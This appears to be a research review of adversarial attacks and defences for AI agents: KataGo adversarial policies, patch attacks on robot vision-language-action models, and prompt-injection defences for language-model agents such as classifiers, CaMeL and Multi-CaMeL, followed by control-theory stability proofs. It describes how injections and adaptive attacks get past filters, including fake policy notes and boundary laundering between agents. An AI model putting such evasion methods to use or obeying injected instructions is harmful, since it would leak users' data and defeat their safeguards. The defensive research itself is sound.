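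Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an attacker by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not see its weights. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's.

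The researchers then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. This rule restricts the agent's actions, much as a safety filter does, so it isn't an input-level defence. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, but a new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different trick.

The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. Against the patched program, the attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7 per cent when it used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits and 72 per cent at 10 million, although the last figure comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, KataGo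 needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players, so its wins against KataGo come from exploiting a specific blind spot. Two other superhuman programs share the blind spot: without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

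KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games even without search, where the earlier version had lost every time. But the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version.

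In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues retested this defence after another year of training and tested two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the weakness. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

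| Defence | New attacker | Visits by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
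| The same | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The developers added examples of this attack and of the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another ring attack beat the May version. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are all easy to defend against. The networks apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general pattern.

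The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo reliably beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. The separately trained attacker stopped improving at a 4 per cent win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo with the same number of visits. But attacks still took much less computing power than was spent on the defender. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 per cent as much, and the attacker from the ninth round used 26 per cent.

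Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find those attacks. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes the same cycle in image classifiers, where most defences responded to specific attacks and new attacks then overcame them.

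Go should be an easier case than driving, since the rules are fixed and the opponent has few options at each move. But KataGo is public, so its attackers could play as many games against it as they liked, whereas the operator of a deployed system can limit how often an attacker practises against it.

### Removing a patch from a robot's view

Recent work on robots tests defences in closed loop more directly. Most of it concerns *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The usual attack is a patch, a printed or digitally added pattern in the camera's view. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch reduced a real robot arm's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another. In simulation, compressing or blurring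 the images as a defence barely weakened the attack.

In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) use the robot's joint sensors to check its vision. They tested seven kinds of patch on the model OpenVLA. The attacker had prepared the patches on only one of four groups of simulated tasks, but they reduced the model's success rate to 10 per cent or less on all four. The patches all distort the model's perception of the robot, for instance by making it mistake the patch for a second arm.

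The defence uses the arm's joint sensors and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It compares this with the places where the model's visual features resemble a robot. If the two are too far apart, it hides the most suspicious parts of the image from the model, a few at a time, until the two agree or it reaches a limit. Wang and colleagues report that this significantly improved task success under attack. They also tried two adaptive attacks, one that kept the robot's appearance intact and one that tried to keep the mismatch small, and both did less damage than the original attacks.

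This is still an input-level defence, but it should be harder to evade than a filter that uses only the image, because it relies on a second source of information that the patch cannot alter. It might not detect a patch that made the model misjudge the position of a cup but left its perception of the arm intact. The defenders also designed both adaptive attacks themselves, and in Go, only newly trained attackers revealed how much the defences had missed.

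Even a perfect filter may act too late. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting an adversarial patch act for part of a task, removing it completely, and giving the robot the rest of its normal time to finish. They used an attack from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) on OpenVLA-OFT, a model that plans eight movements at a time, or 0.4 seconds of motion.

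For comparison, they also disturbed the robot in three other ways for the same length of time. One was a patch of the same size with random content. The other two added errors directly to the robot's movements, as large as those the attack had caused. The errors were either in a new random direction each time or always in the same direction. The table shows how often the robot still completed its task in LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks. Undisturbed runs always succeeded.

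| Duration after the attack took effect | Attack | Same-size errors, one direction | Same-size errors, random directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After two seconds of attack, only 25 of 69 runs were still recoverable, even though the camera image was clean again. Errors of the same size that did not come from the attack did far less harm, even when they all pointed the same way. The attack evidently pushes the robot towards situations that are especially hard to recover from, such as a displaced or badly gripped object. An open-loop test measures the average error per step, so it would not distinguish the attack's errors from the less harmful ones.

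The comparison required unusually exact resets, but the simulator's standard snapshot left out the gripper's current command and some details of the scene, so a resumed run could differ from the original even if nobody had changed anything. Wu and colleagues corrected this and checked that replayed runs matched exactly. The patch was digital and stayed at a fixed place in the image, so a printed one seen from changing angles may behave differently.

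They also trained the model on situations that attacks had produced, using the movements it would have made with a clean image as the correct answers, a method similar to DAgger. With the patch still in view, the retrained model completed 47.4 per cent of tasks if it took over after 0.4 seconds, compared with 7.7 per cent for the original. The benefit shrank considerably when it took over later. Tests of patch detectors should therefore report response time as well as accuracy.

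### Where these defences are enough

Input-level defences work best against disturbances that do not adapt, such as dirt, glare and sensor noise, which are not chosen to exploit an agent's weak points. The random patch in the robot experiment did little lasting harm. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* found that training on altered camera images also helped in closed-loop driving.

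These defences can also work well against a known attack. Adding a few ring positions to KataGo's training almost eliminated its losses to the original attacker, with little downside. Such protection is useful if many people copy the same attack and few can develop a new one, as might happen with a patch published for others to print. It lasts until someone trains a new attack against the updated system.

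The rest of the loop can make even a mediocre defence sufficient. For example, a filter might restore the detector's view in only one frame in ten. If frames are independent and the tracker drops an object only after 60 missed frames in a row, an attacker would have a 0.2 per cent chance of hiding the object for those 60 frames. If the tracker drops it after six, the chance would be 53 per cent. In a loop that damps deviations, even a filter that only halves the errors helps permanently.

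Before choosing a filter, developers can find out which kind of loop they have by nudging the undefended agent, as Goyal did with robot arms. These nudges should include errors from a real attack, because random errors of the same size would have made the robot in the patch experiment look far more resilient than it was.

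## Input-level defences in language-model agents

Unless other parts of the system limit what an email assistant can do, a defence on its inputs has to stop nearly every attack. One injected sentence can lead the assistant to send out a security code with a single tool call, and no later step can take the message back. A car has more room for error because it can miss a stop sign in most camera frames and still stop in time.

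### Marking, screening and training

The simplest defences change only the prompt. A developer can put delimiters around everything a tool returns, encode that text to distinguish it from the user's words (*spotlighting*), or repeat the user's request after it (*sandwiching*). All of these rely on the model to follow a convention that nothing enforces. An attacker can include fake delimiters, or present the malicious action as a necessary part of the user's task, in which case repeating the request doesn't help.

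Most classifiers that screen tool outputs for injections are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. Two more elaborate detectors test for an injection's effect. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under test, and treats failure as a sign that the model has followed instructions in the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably come from an injection. Both kinds of screening work only if malicious text, or its effect, is recognisably different from that of legitimate text.

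Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt at the top, the user below it and tool outputs at the bottom. OpenAI reports that such training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between the system prompt and the user from 0.84 to 0.95, but slightly lowered its win rate against an older model in ordinary conversation, from 0.71 to 0.66. The ranking helps only if the model detects a conflict, and a planted note that looks like instructions for completing the user's task may not appear to conflict with anything.

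Adversarial training assumes that later attacks will resemble the ones in training.

### Attackers who know the defence

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences, including delimiters, sandwiching, paraphrasing, three detectors and adversarial training. Their two agents were built on small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and they tested them on 100 cases from InjecAgent. The attacker knew the defence and had full access to the models. For each case, a program searched for text that, when added to the injection, made the agent call the attacker's tool. If the defence was a detector, the text also had to avoid triggering it.

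The original injections succeeded 56 per cent of the time against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9 per cent of the time against the Llama agent. Adversarial training cut the Vicuna figure to 12 per cent. The optimised injections succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against every defence on both agents. A trained classifier flagged 61 per cent of the original injections, but 1 per cent of the optimised ones on one agent and 10 per cent on the other.

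Zhan and colleagues assumed that the agent had already opened the attacker's material, and they scored only the agent's next one or two outputs. Their experiment is therefore close to an open-loop test. It shows that a filter can fail but doesn't measure how often a whole task would end in harm.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took on 12 published defences with far more computing power. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose whichever method seemed most promising for each defence: gradients, reinforcement learning or a genetic search. They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. These are some of the results for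 prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | Mark outside text or repeat the request | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor | Classify inputs | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies inputs | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

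Meta-SecAlign had reported that 2 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1 per cent for these attacks against the two prompting defences. The defences were tested on different models and tasks, so the table does not rank them.

The attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. They could query the system as often as they liked, and the search against the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score. The results therefore show that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but they do not show how often real attackers will succeed.

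On a subset of cases, the human contestants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Automated attackers have improved since. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its attacking model, GPT-Red, found a working indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6

OpenAI now uses GPT-Red to train its models as well as to test them. In August 2026, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time, according to TechRepublic. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often, at 2.94 per cent against the smaller Luna.

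OpenAI published results for the next generation in October, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The Chinese news report by 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the scores, which correspond to these failure rates:

| Model | Instruction-ranking test | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

In the first test, Sol almost never lets a lower-ranked instruction override a higher one, but indirect attacks succeed hundreds of times more often. An agent that reads other people's emails is exposed to such attacks. They succeed against Sol 2.87 per cent of the time, only modestly less than the 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 in August, and the rate for Luna has risen, though OpenAI may have changed the test in between. At Sol's rate, an attacker with 24 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

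The tests also use the same automated attacker as the training. In Go, KataGo reliably beat the attackers it had trained against and then lost to new ones. Language models may have the same problem, since Gray Swan's newer automated attacker broke Claude Opus 5 far more often than the older one did.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

The choice of training attacks seems to matter more than their number. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training material. Each attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and produced 4,282. *PIPETTE* then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks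 that neither had seen. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, presented this result as a case where training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The four set-ups covered two models and two training methods, and the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent in three of them. But apart from the 19 against 11, the differences were only one or two tasks. Zorz notes that the 40 tasks were ones in which simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model. Both agents in the comparison were trained on attacks, so it does not show that such training is worse than none.

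He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept reusing a few tricks, such as pretending that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers had incentives to vary their output, but these were based on differences in wording. The researchers' attacker, part of the PIPETTE system, uses a language model to describe how each successful injection works and breaks the descriptions into recurring strategies. It earns an extra reward for a successful attack that the known strategies do not explain. It collected 8,299 injections from Qwen3-4B, even more than PISmith did. Training on them still produced the most robust agent in all four set-ups, so a large collection is evidently not a handicap if it is varied.

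The full PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned call serves the user's request. Against a search that could rewrite its injection about 250 times per task, the system reduced the share of tasks hijacked from 70 to 5 per cent on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5 to 10 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by source, but the search still hijacked 37 of the 40 tasks before the defence was added.

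These results are promising, but the attacker was weak. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, with no instructions about how to defeat PIPETTE. The same search hijacked a Llama agent protected by Meta-SecAlign in only 12.5 per cent of tasks, whereas the attack by Nasr and colleagues had a 96 per cent success rate against that defence. The two tests used different models and tasks, and the Llama agent was hard to hijack even without protection, but a stronger attacker might well defeat PIPETTE more often too.

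### What a check on one input cannot see

Even if a filter recognised every piece of text that was malicious by itself, an agent could still do harm over several steps that each look innocent. For example, one email might ask the assistant to update a supplier's address in the contacts, and another, a week later, might ask it to send the supplier this month's invoices. Each is a normal office request, but if the new address belongs to an attacker, the two together send the invoices to the attacker. A filter that judges one message at a time cannot detect this.

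The agent's memory makes this worse. If the assistant saves the false address or summarises a poisoned email in its notes, it later reads back its own words, which a filter on incoming mail doesn't check. Two of the agents in the *Agent-Fence* tests were less vulnerable to some attacks without persistent memory. An injection can also spread through the agent's output. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in simulated environments, OpenAI's red team found injections that made agents copy them into email replies, files and Slack posts. Other agents, or the same agent later, may then read them.

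Whether a permitted action is wrong can also depend entirely on the circumstances. For example, an assistant may need permission to delete files, and a note saying that company policy requires it to delete a certain file may be genuine. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one of the successful attacks against a classifier was a fake note of this kind. Nothing in its wording showed that it was false, and the classifier had no access to the real policy. A stricter classifier would block more genuine notes, like the detector that made every user task in AgentDyn fail.

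In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give a general account of these problems. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described how fighter pilots make decisions by repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot could mostly trust what he observed, because an enemy had to overcome physical constraints to fake a radar return. An AI agent goes through the same cycle, but it has to read untrusted sources to be useful, so an adversary can supply its observations directly. The agent's conversation history then carries any contamination into later rounds. Clearing the history also removes context the agent needs, and summarising it may preserve the injection.

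Schneier and Raghavan conclude that agents need integrity, meaning some assurance that their data, context and interpretation have not been corrupted, and that it must be built into the architecture rather than added as a feature. They think prompt injection may be unsolvable in today's language models because these models have no way to mark some words as more privileged than others. They also argue that an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security.

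The essay contains no experiments, but its account of language models fits the adaptive evaluations well. Its pessimistic conclusion about whole agents is harder to justify, because engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Ordinary software around the model can track where each piece of text came from, even if the model cannot.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt to do this. It splits the agent into two language models. The *planner* receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the data the tools return, and writes a short program to complete the task. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted data and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from and can check security rules before each tool call.

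Suppose that a user asks the assistant to find the notes of the last meeting and email a summary to Julie. In simplified form, the planner writes:

```
notes = search_drive("last meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to="Julie", body=summary)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the notes without showing them to the planner. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes telling the assistant to send them to an outside address, the quarantined model reads it while writing the summary and may try to follow it, but can only return text. When the interpreter reaches the third line, it has a record that the recipient came from the user and the body came from the notes, so it can apply a rule about who may receive material from that file. The email goes to Julie, because the program has no line that sends anything elsewhere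 and the notes cannot add one.

CaMeL cuts part of the agent's feedback loop. What the agent reads can determine which of the planner's prewritten branches runs, but it cannot add a new course of action. This guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is.

He et al. compared CaMeL with other defences on Qwen3-4B, using AgentDojo and five kinds of fixed attack. They counted a user's task as successful under attack even if the attacker also succeeded.

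| Defence | Attack success rate | Task success under attack | Task success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

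PIPETTE has the best figures in every column, so an input-level defence can do better than CaMeL against a fixed set of attacks. The comparison leaves out attackers who adapt, the kind CaMeL is designed to withstand. The last column covers 97 tasks, so one percentage point is about one task, and most of the differences there could be chance.

### When agents give each other instructions

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but many systems now have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built such a system from three agents, each with its own CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, had it summarised and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. An injection in the database did not affect the coordinator's or the database agent's program. But the coordinator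 included the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They assume that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's output to another tool or agent. They then prove that, in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, some request puts outside text into an agent's instructions.

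Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which it cannot see. The data keeps a record of where it came from. The instructions must not contain anything derived from a tool, and the interpreter rejects messages that break this rule.

The test of Multi-CaMeL used a version of AgentDojo with several agents, and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and zero with Multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeLs used boundary laundering. For a single model, zero successes in 949 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4 per cent, and that limit applies only to attacks like these. GPT-5.5 also had a rate of zero without CaMeL, which suggests that the benchmark's fixed attacks are too easy for the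 best models.

EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that, on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test of delegated professional work, Multi-CaMeL's task success was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than that of individual CaMeLs. Individual CaMeLs had already lowered success by 21.6 points, so the total loss compared with an unprotected system was about 25 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points.

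Some of CaMeL's drawbacks arise because the planner has to write code that processes a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool. Stronger models are better at writing such code, but no planner can foresee everything, and an agent that cannot change its plan cannot make full use of the error messages that help agents recover from mistakes. CaMeL would also treat the helpful instructions in AgentDyn as data, so tasks that depend on those instructions would fail unless the planner had foreseen the instructions.

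### What CaMeL does not protect

CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than their content. The injected line in the meeting notes could still make the quarantined model write a false summary or include a malicious link, and the assistant would send it to Julie as planned. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to "the person named in the notes", the attacker could change the name, and the program would run as written but send the email to the wrong person.

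Only the security rules can stop such an attack, for example by forbidding emails to outsiders that contain material from private files. Somebody has to write those rules for each organisation. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the rules off in all their experiments so that the results would not depend on an arbitrary choice of rules. Their experiments therefore did not measure how well rules work or how many legitimate tasks they would block.

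CaMeL's interpreter may have weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that its programs use a restricted form of Python, in which features such as exceptions make it difficult to guarantee where information can flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops of limited length. It also compares CaMeL with a sandbox that only controls which services an agent can reach. If the sandbox permits email, an agent compromised by prompt injection can send out secrets in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check the message's contents and where each part came from.

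Memory also remains a gap. If a developer lets the planner read saved notes as trusted context, text from an old email can reach the planner through them a week later. Multi-CaMeL's separation between instructions and data could in principle extend to stored notes, but the experiments did not cover shared memory or agents that communicate as equals.

### The case for input-level defences

Input-level defences are easy to add and can work with almost any agent. Sandwiching takes one extra line in the prompt. In the comparison on Qwen3-4B, it halved the success rate of fixed attacks, and the agent completed one fewer of the 97 tasks when not under attack. A classifier needs no change to the model. Nasr and colleagues broke four classifiers but still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers. Many attackers will be unsophisticated, since copying a known injection is much easier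 than running a search with hundreds of queries against a system that may lock the attacker out.

The choice of defence also depends on what happens after an alarm. PromptGuard discards the entire tool output when it detects an injection, so the agent loses the legitimate information too, and task success under attack fell from 44.5 to 25.5 per cent as a result. PIPETTE's agent learned to ignore the injection and use the rest of the output, and its task success rose to 57.9 per cent. If an attacker only wants to stop the assistant from working, a filter that discards the whole email may have that effect.

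These defences may be enough for an assistant that can only read and summarise, because a successful injection produces at worst a misleading summary. An assistant that can send money or delete files also needs limits on its actions, and adding more filters is a poor substitute for them. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but an attacker can search for text that gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues found such text. A rule that the assistant may send security codes only to the user's own address is a better second layer, because rewording the injection does not change the address.

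## Proving that a control loop stays stable

A rule about who may receive a security code covers only one kind of action. When engineers can describe a machine's motion in equations, control theory can sometimes prove that every run from a given set of starting states will go well, including runs nobody has tried. The one-number model of a vehicle, $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + e(t)$, is enough to explain how such proofs work.

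### Equilibrium, stability and Lyapunov functions

Suppose first that the agent makes no new errors, so $e(t) = 0$. An *equilibrium* is a state that the loop stays in once it gets there. For the vehicle, the equilibrium is $x = 0$, the intended path.

An equilibrium $x^*$ is *stable* if every run that starts close enough to it stays as close as anyone could ask. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, give the exact condition: for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that

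$$\|x(0) - x^*\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|x(t) - x^*\| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0 .$$

The equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, all runs that start within some distance of it converge to it. With $a = 0.8$, the path is asymptotically stable. With $a = 1$, deviations persist, so it is only stable. With $a = 1.05$, they grow, so it is unstable.

Checking these definitions directly would mean calculating every run, which is rarely possible with a neural controller. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way round this. It uses a function of the state that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Let $f(x)$ now stand for the state one step after $x$, with the policy and the environment combined. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ is continuous and satisfies

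$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; V(f(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{for } x \ne x^* .$$

If such a function exists near the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If $V$ never rises but does not always fall, the equilibrium is still stable. The conditions concern single steps, so checking them does not require computing a whole run.

For the vehicle, $V(x) = x^2$ is a natural candidate, and each step multiplies it by $a^2$. With $a = 0.8$ it falls by 36 per cent per step, which proves asymptotic stability. With $a = 1$ it stays the same, and with $a = 1.05$ it rises by about 10 per cent. In more complicated systems, a failed candidate does not prove instability, because a different function may work.

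### The region of attraction

With $a = 0.8$, the model vehicle returns to its path from any distance. No real vehicle does, because its steering has limits. Suppose that the deviation would grow by 5 per cent per step without steering, and that the controller removes a quarter of it but never more than 0.1 m:

$$x(t+1) = 1.05\,x(t) - u(t), \qquad u(t) = 0.25\,x(t), \text{ limited to between } -0.1 \text{ and } 0.1 .$$

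Within 0.4 m of the path, this is the loop with $a = 0.8$. Further out, the correction stays at 0.1 m while the drift grows with distance. The two cancel at 2 m, and beyond that the vehicle keeps drifting away. The *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its equilibrium, therefore consists of all deviations of less than 2 m.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on proving such properties by computer, use a slightly stricter test. $V$ must fall by at least a fixed share $\kappa$ at every step,

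$$V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

for all states in a set that no run leaves. That set then lies inside the region of attraction. A convenient choice is a *sublevel set*, which contains all states where $V$ is below some number $\rho$, since a run cannot leave it while $V$ falls. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the function $x^2$ proves that the vehicle returns from up to about 1.8 m. The proof misses the last 0.2 m because $V$ falls by less than 1 per cent per step there. Certified regions are usually smaller than the true ones, though never larger if the proof is right.

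### Bounded errors and the small-gain condition

A real agent keeps making errors, so its state may never settle exactly. Eduardo Sontag introduced *input-to-state stability* in 1989 for this situation. It requires a bound with two terms:

$$|x(t)| \le \beta\big(|x(0)|,\, t\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s<t} |e(s)|\Big).$$

The term $\beta$ covers the starting deviation and shrinks to zero as time passes. The term $\gamma$ is zero without disturbances and grows with the largest one so far. For the vehicle with $a = 0.8$ and no steering limit, the bound is

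$$|x(t)| \le 0.8^t\,|x(0)| + 5 \max_{s<t} |e(s)| ,$$

where the second term is the familiar 0.5 m for errors of up to 0.1 m. With $a = 1$ there is no such bound, because errors can add up indefinitely.

The function $x^2$ gives the same limit of 0.5 m. Completing the square shows that

$$V(x(t+1)) \le 0.8\,V(x(t)) + 5\,e(t)^2 .$$

If $V$ is at most 0.25 and the error is at most 0.1 m, then $V$ is at most $0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$ after the step, so a vehicle within 0.5 m stays within 0.5 m. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a general version of this argument, which a computer can check for neural controllers under bounded disturbances.

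With limited steering, the size of the errors matters much more. If errors can reach 0.05 m, the vehicle returns from anywhere within 1 m, half the original distance. If they can exceed 0.08 m, no starting point is safe, because a series of errors in one direction can carry the vehicle off even from the middle of its path. An input-level defence that halves the maximum error from 0.1 to 0.05 m would therefore provide a guarantee that was missing before: a vehicle starting within 1 m is held indefinitely.

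So far the errors have had a fixed limit, but a vision system may get worse as the vehicle leaves its usual position. Suppose that its error is at most $0.05 + c\,|x|$ metres. The vehicle turns errors into deviations, and the vision system turns deviations into further errors. The *gain* of each part is the most by which it can amplify its input, apart from a constant. The *small-gain theorem* guarantees that signals in such a loop stay bounded if both gains are finite and

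$$\gamma_1 \gamma_2 < 1 .$$

With $a = 0.8$ and no steering limit, the vehicle's gain is 5 and the vision system's is $c$, so $c$ must be below 0.2. For a vehicle that starts on its path,

$$|x| \le 5\,(0.05 + c\,|x|), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad |x| \le \frac{0.25}{1 - 5c} .$$

With $c = 0.1$, the vehicle stays within 0.5 m. If the constant part of the error is zero and $V = x^2$, the threshold is the same, because $V$ falls if $0.8 + 5c^2 < 1$.

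The theorem lets engineers draw a conclusion about the loop from separate tests of its parts. They could measure $c$ in an open-loop test, provided the test includes images from off the path, like those from Codevilla's side cameras. However, the condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the direction of the errors. If the vision system's error were $-0.3x$, the product of the gains would be 1.5, but the errors would push the vehicle back towards its path and it would settle faster than before.

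### Staying safe without settling

A stable loop is not necessarily safe. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) points out that the Lyapunov conditions allow a system to stray far from its equilibrium before it returns. For example, a car could swerve, hit another car and then settle back in the middle of its lane. A loop can also be safe without settling, as when a car weaves 30 cm to each side forever but stays in its lane.

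A *barrier function* $h$ deals with safety directly. It is zero or positive at the states in a safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the condition is

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes during a run and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. At the edge, $h$ is zero and may not fall any further, so a run that starts inside never leaves. If every safe state has at least one available action that meets the condition, $h$ is a *control barrier function*.

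A *safety filter* can then check each action that a policy proposes. It passes the action unchanged if the condition holds, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that meets it. Suppose that a car drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. A suitable function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop,

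$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} .$$

With acceleration $u$, $h$ changes at the rate $-v(1 + u/5)$, so the filter must enforce

$$u \le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Distance left after an emergency stop | What the filter allows, in m/s² |
|---|---|---|
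| 90 m | 50 m | Acceleration of up to 1.25 |
| 80 m | 40 m | Constant speed or braking |
| 60 m | 20 m | Braking of at least 2.5 |
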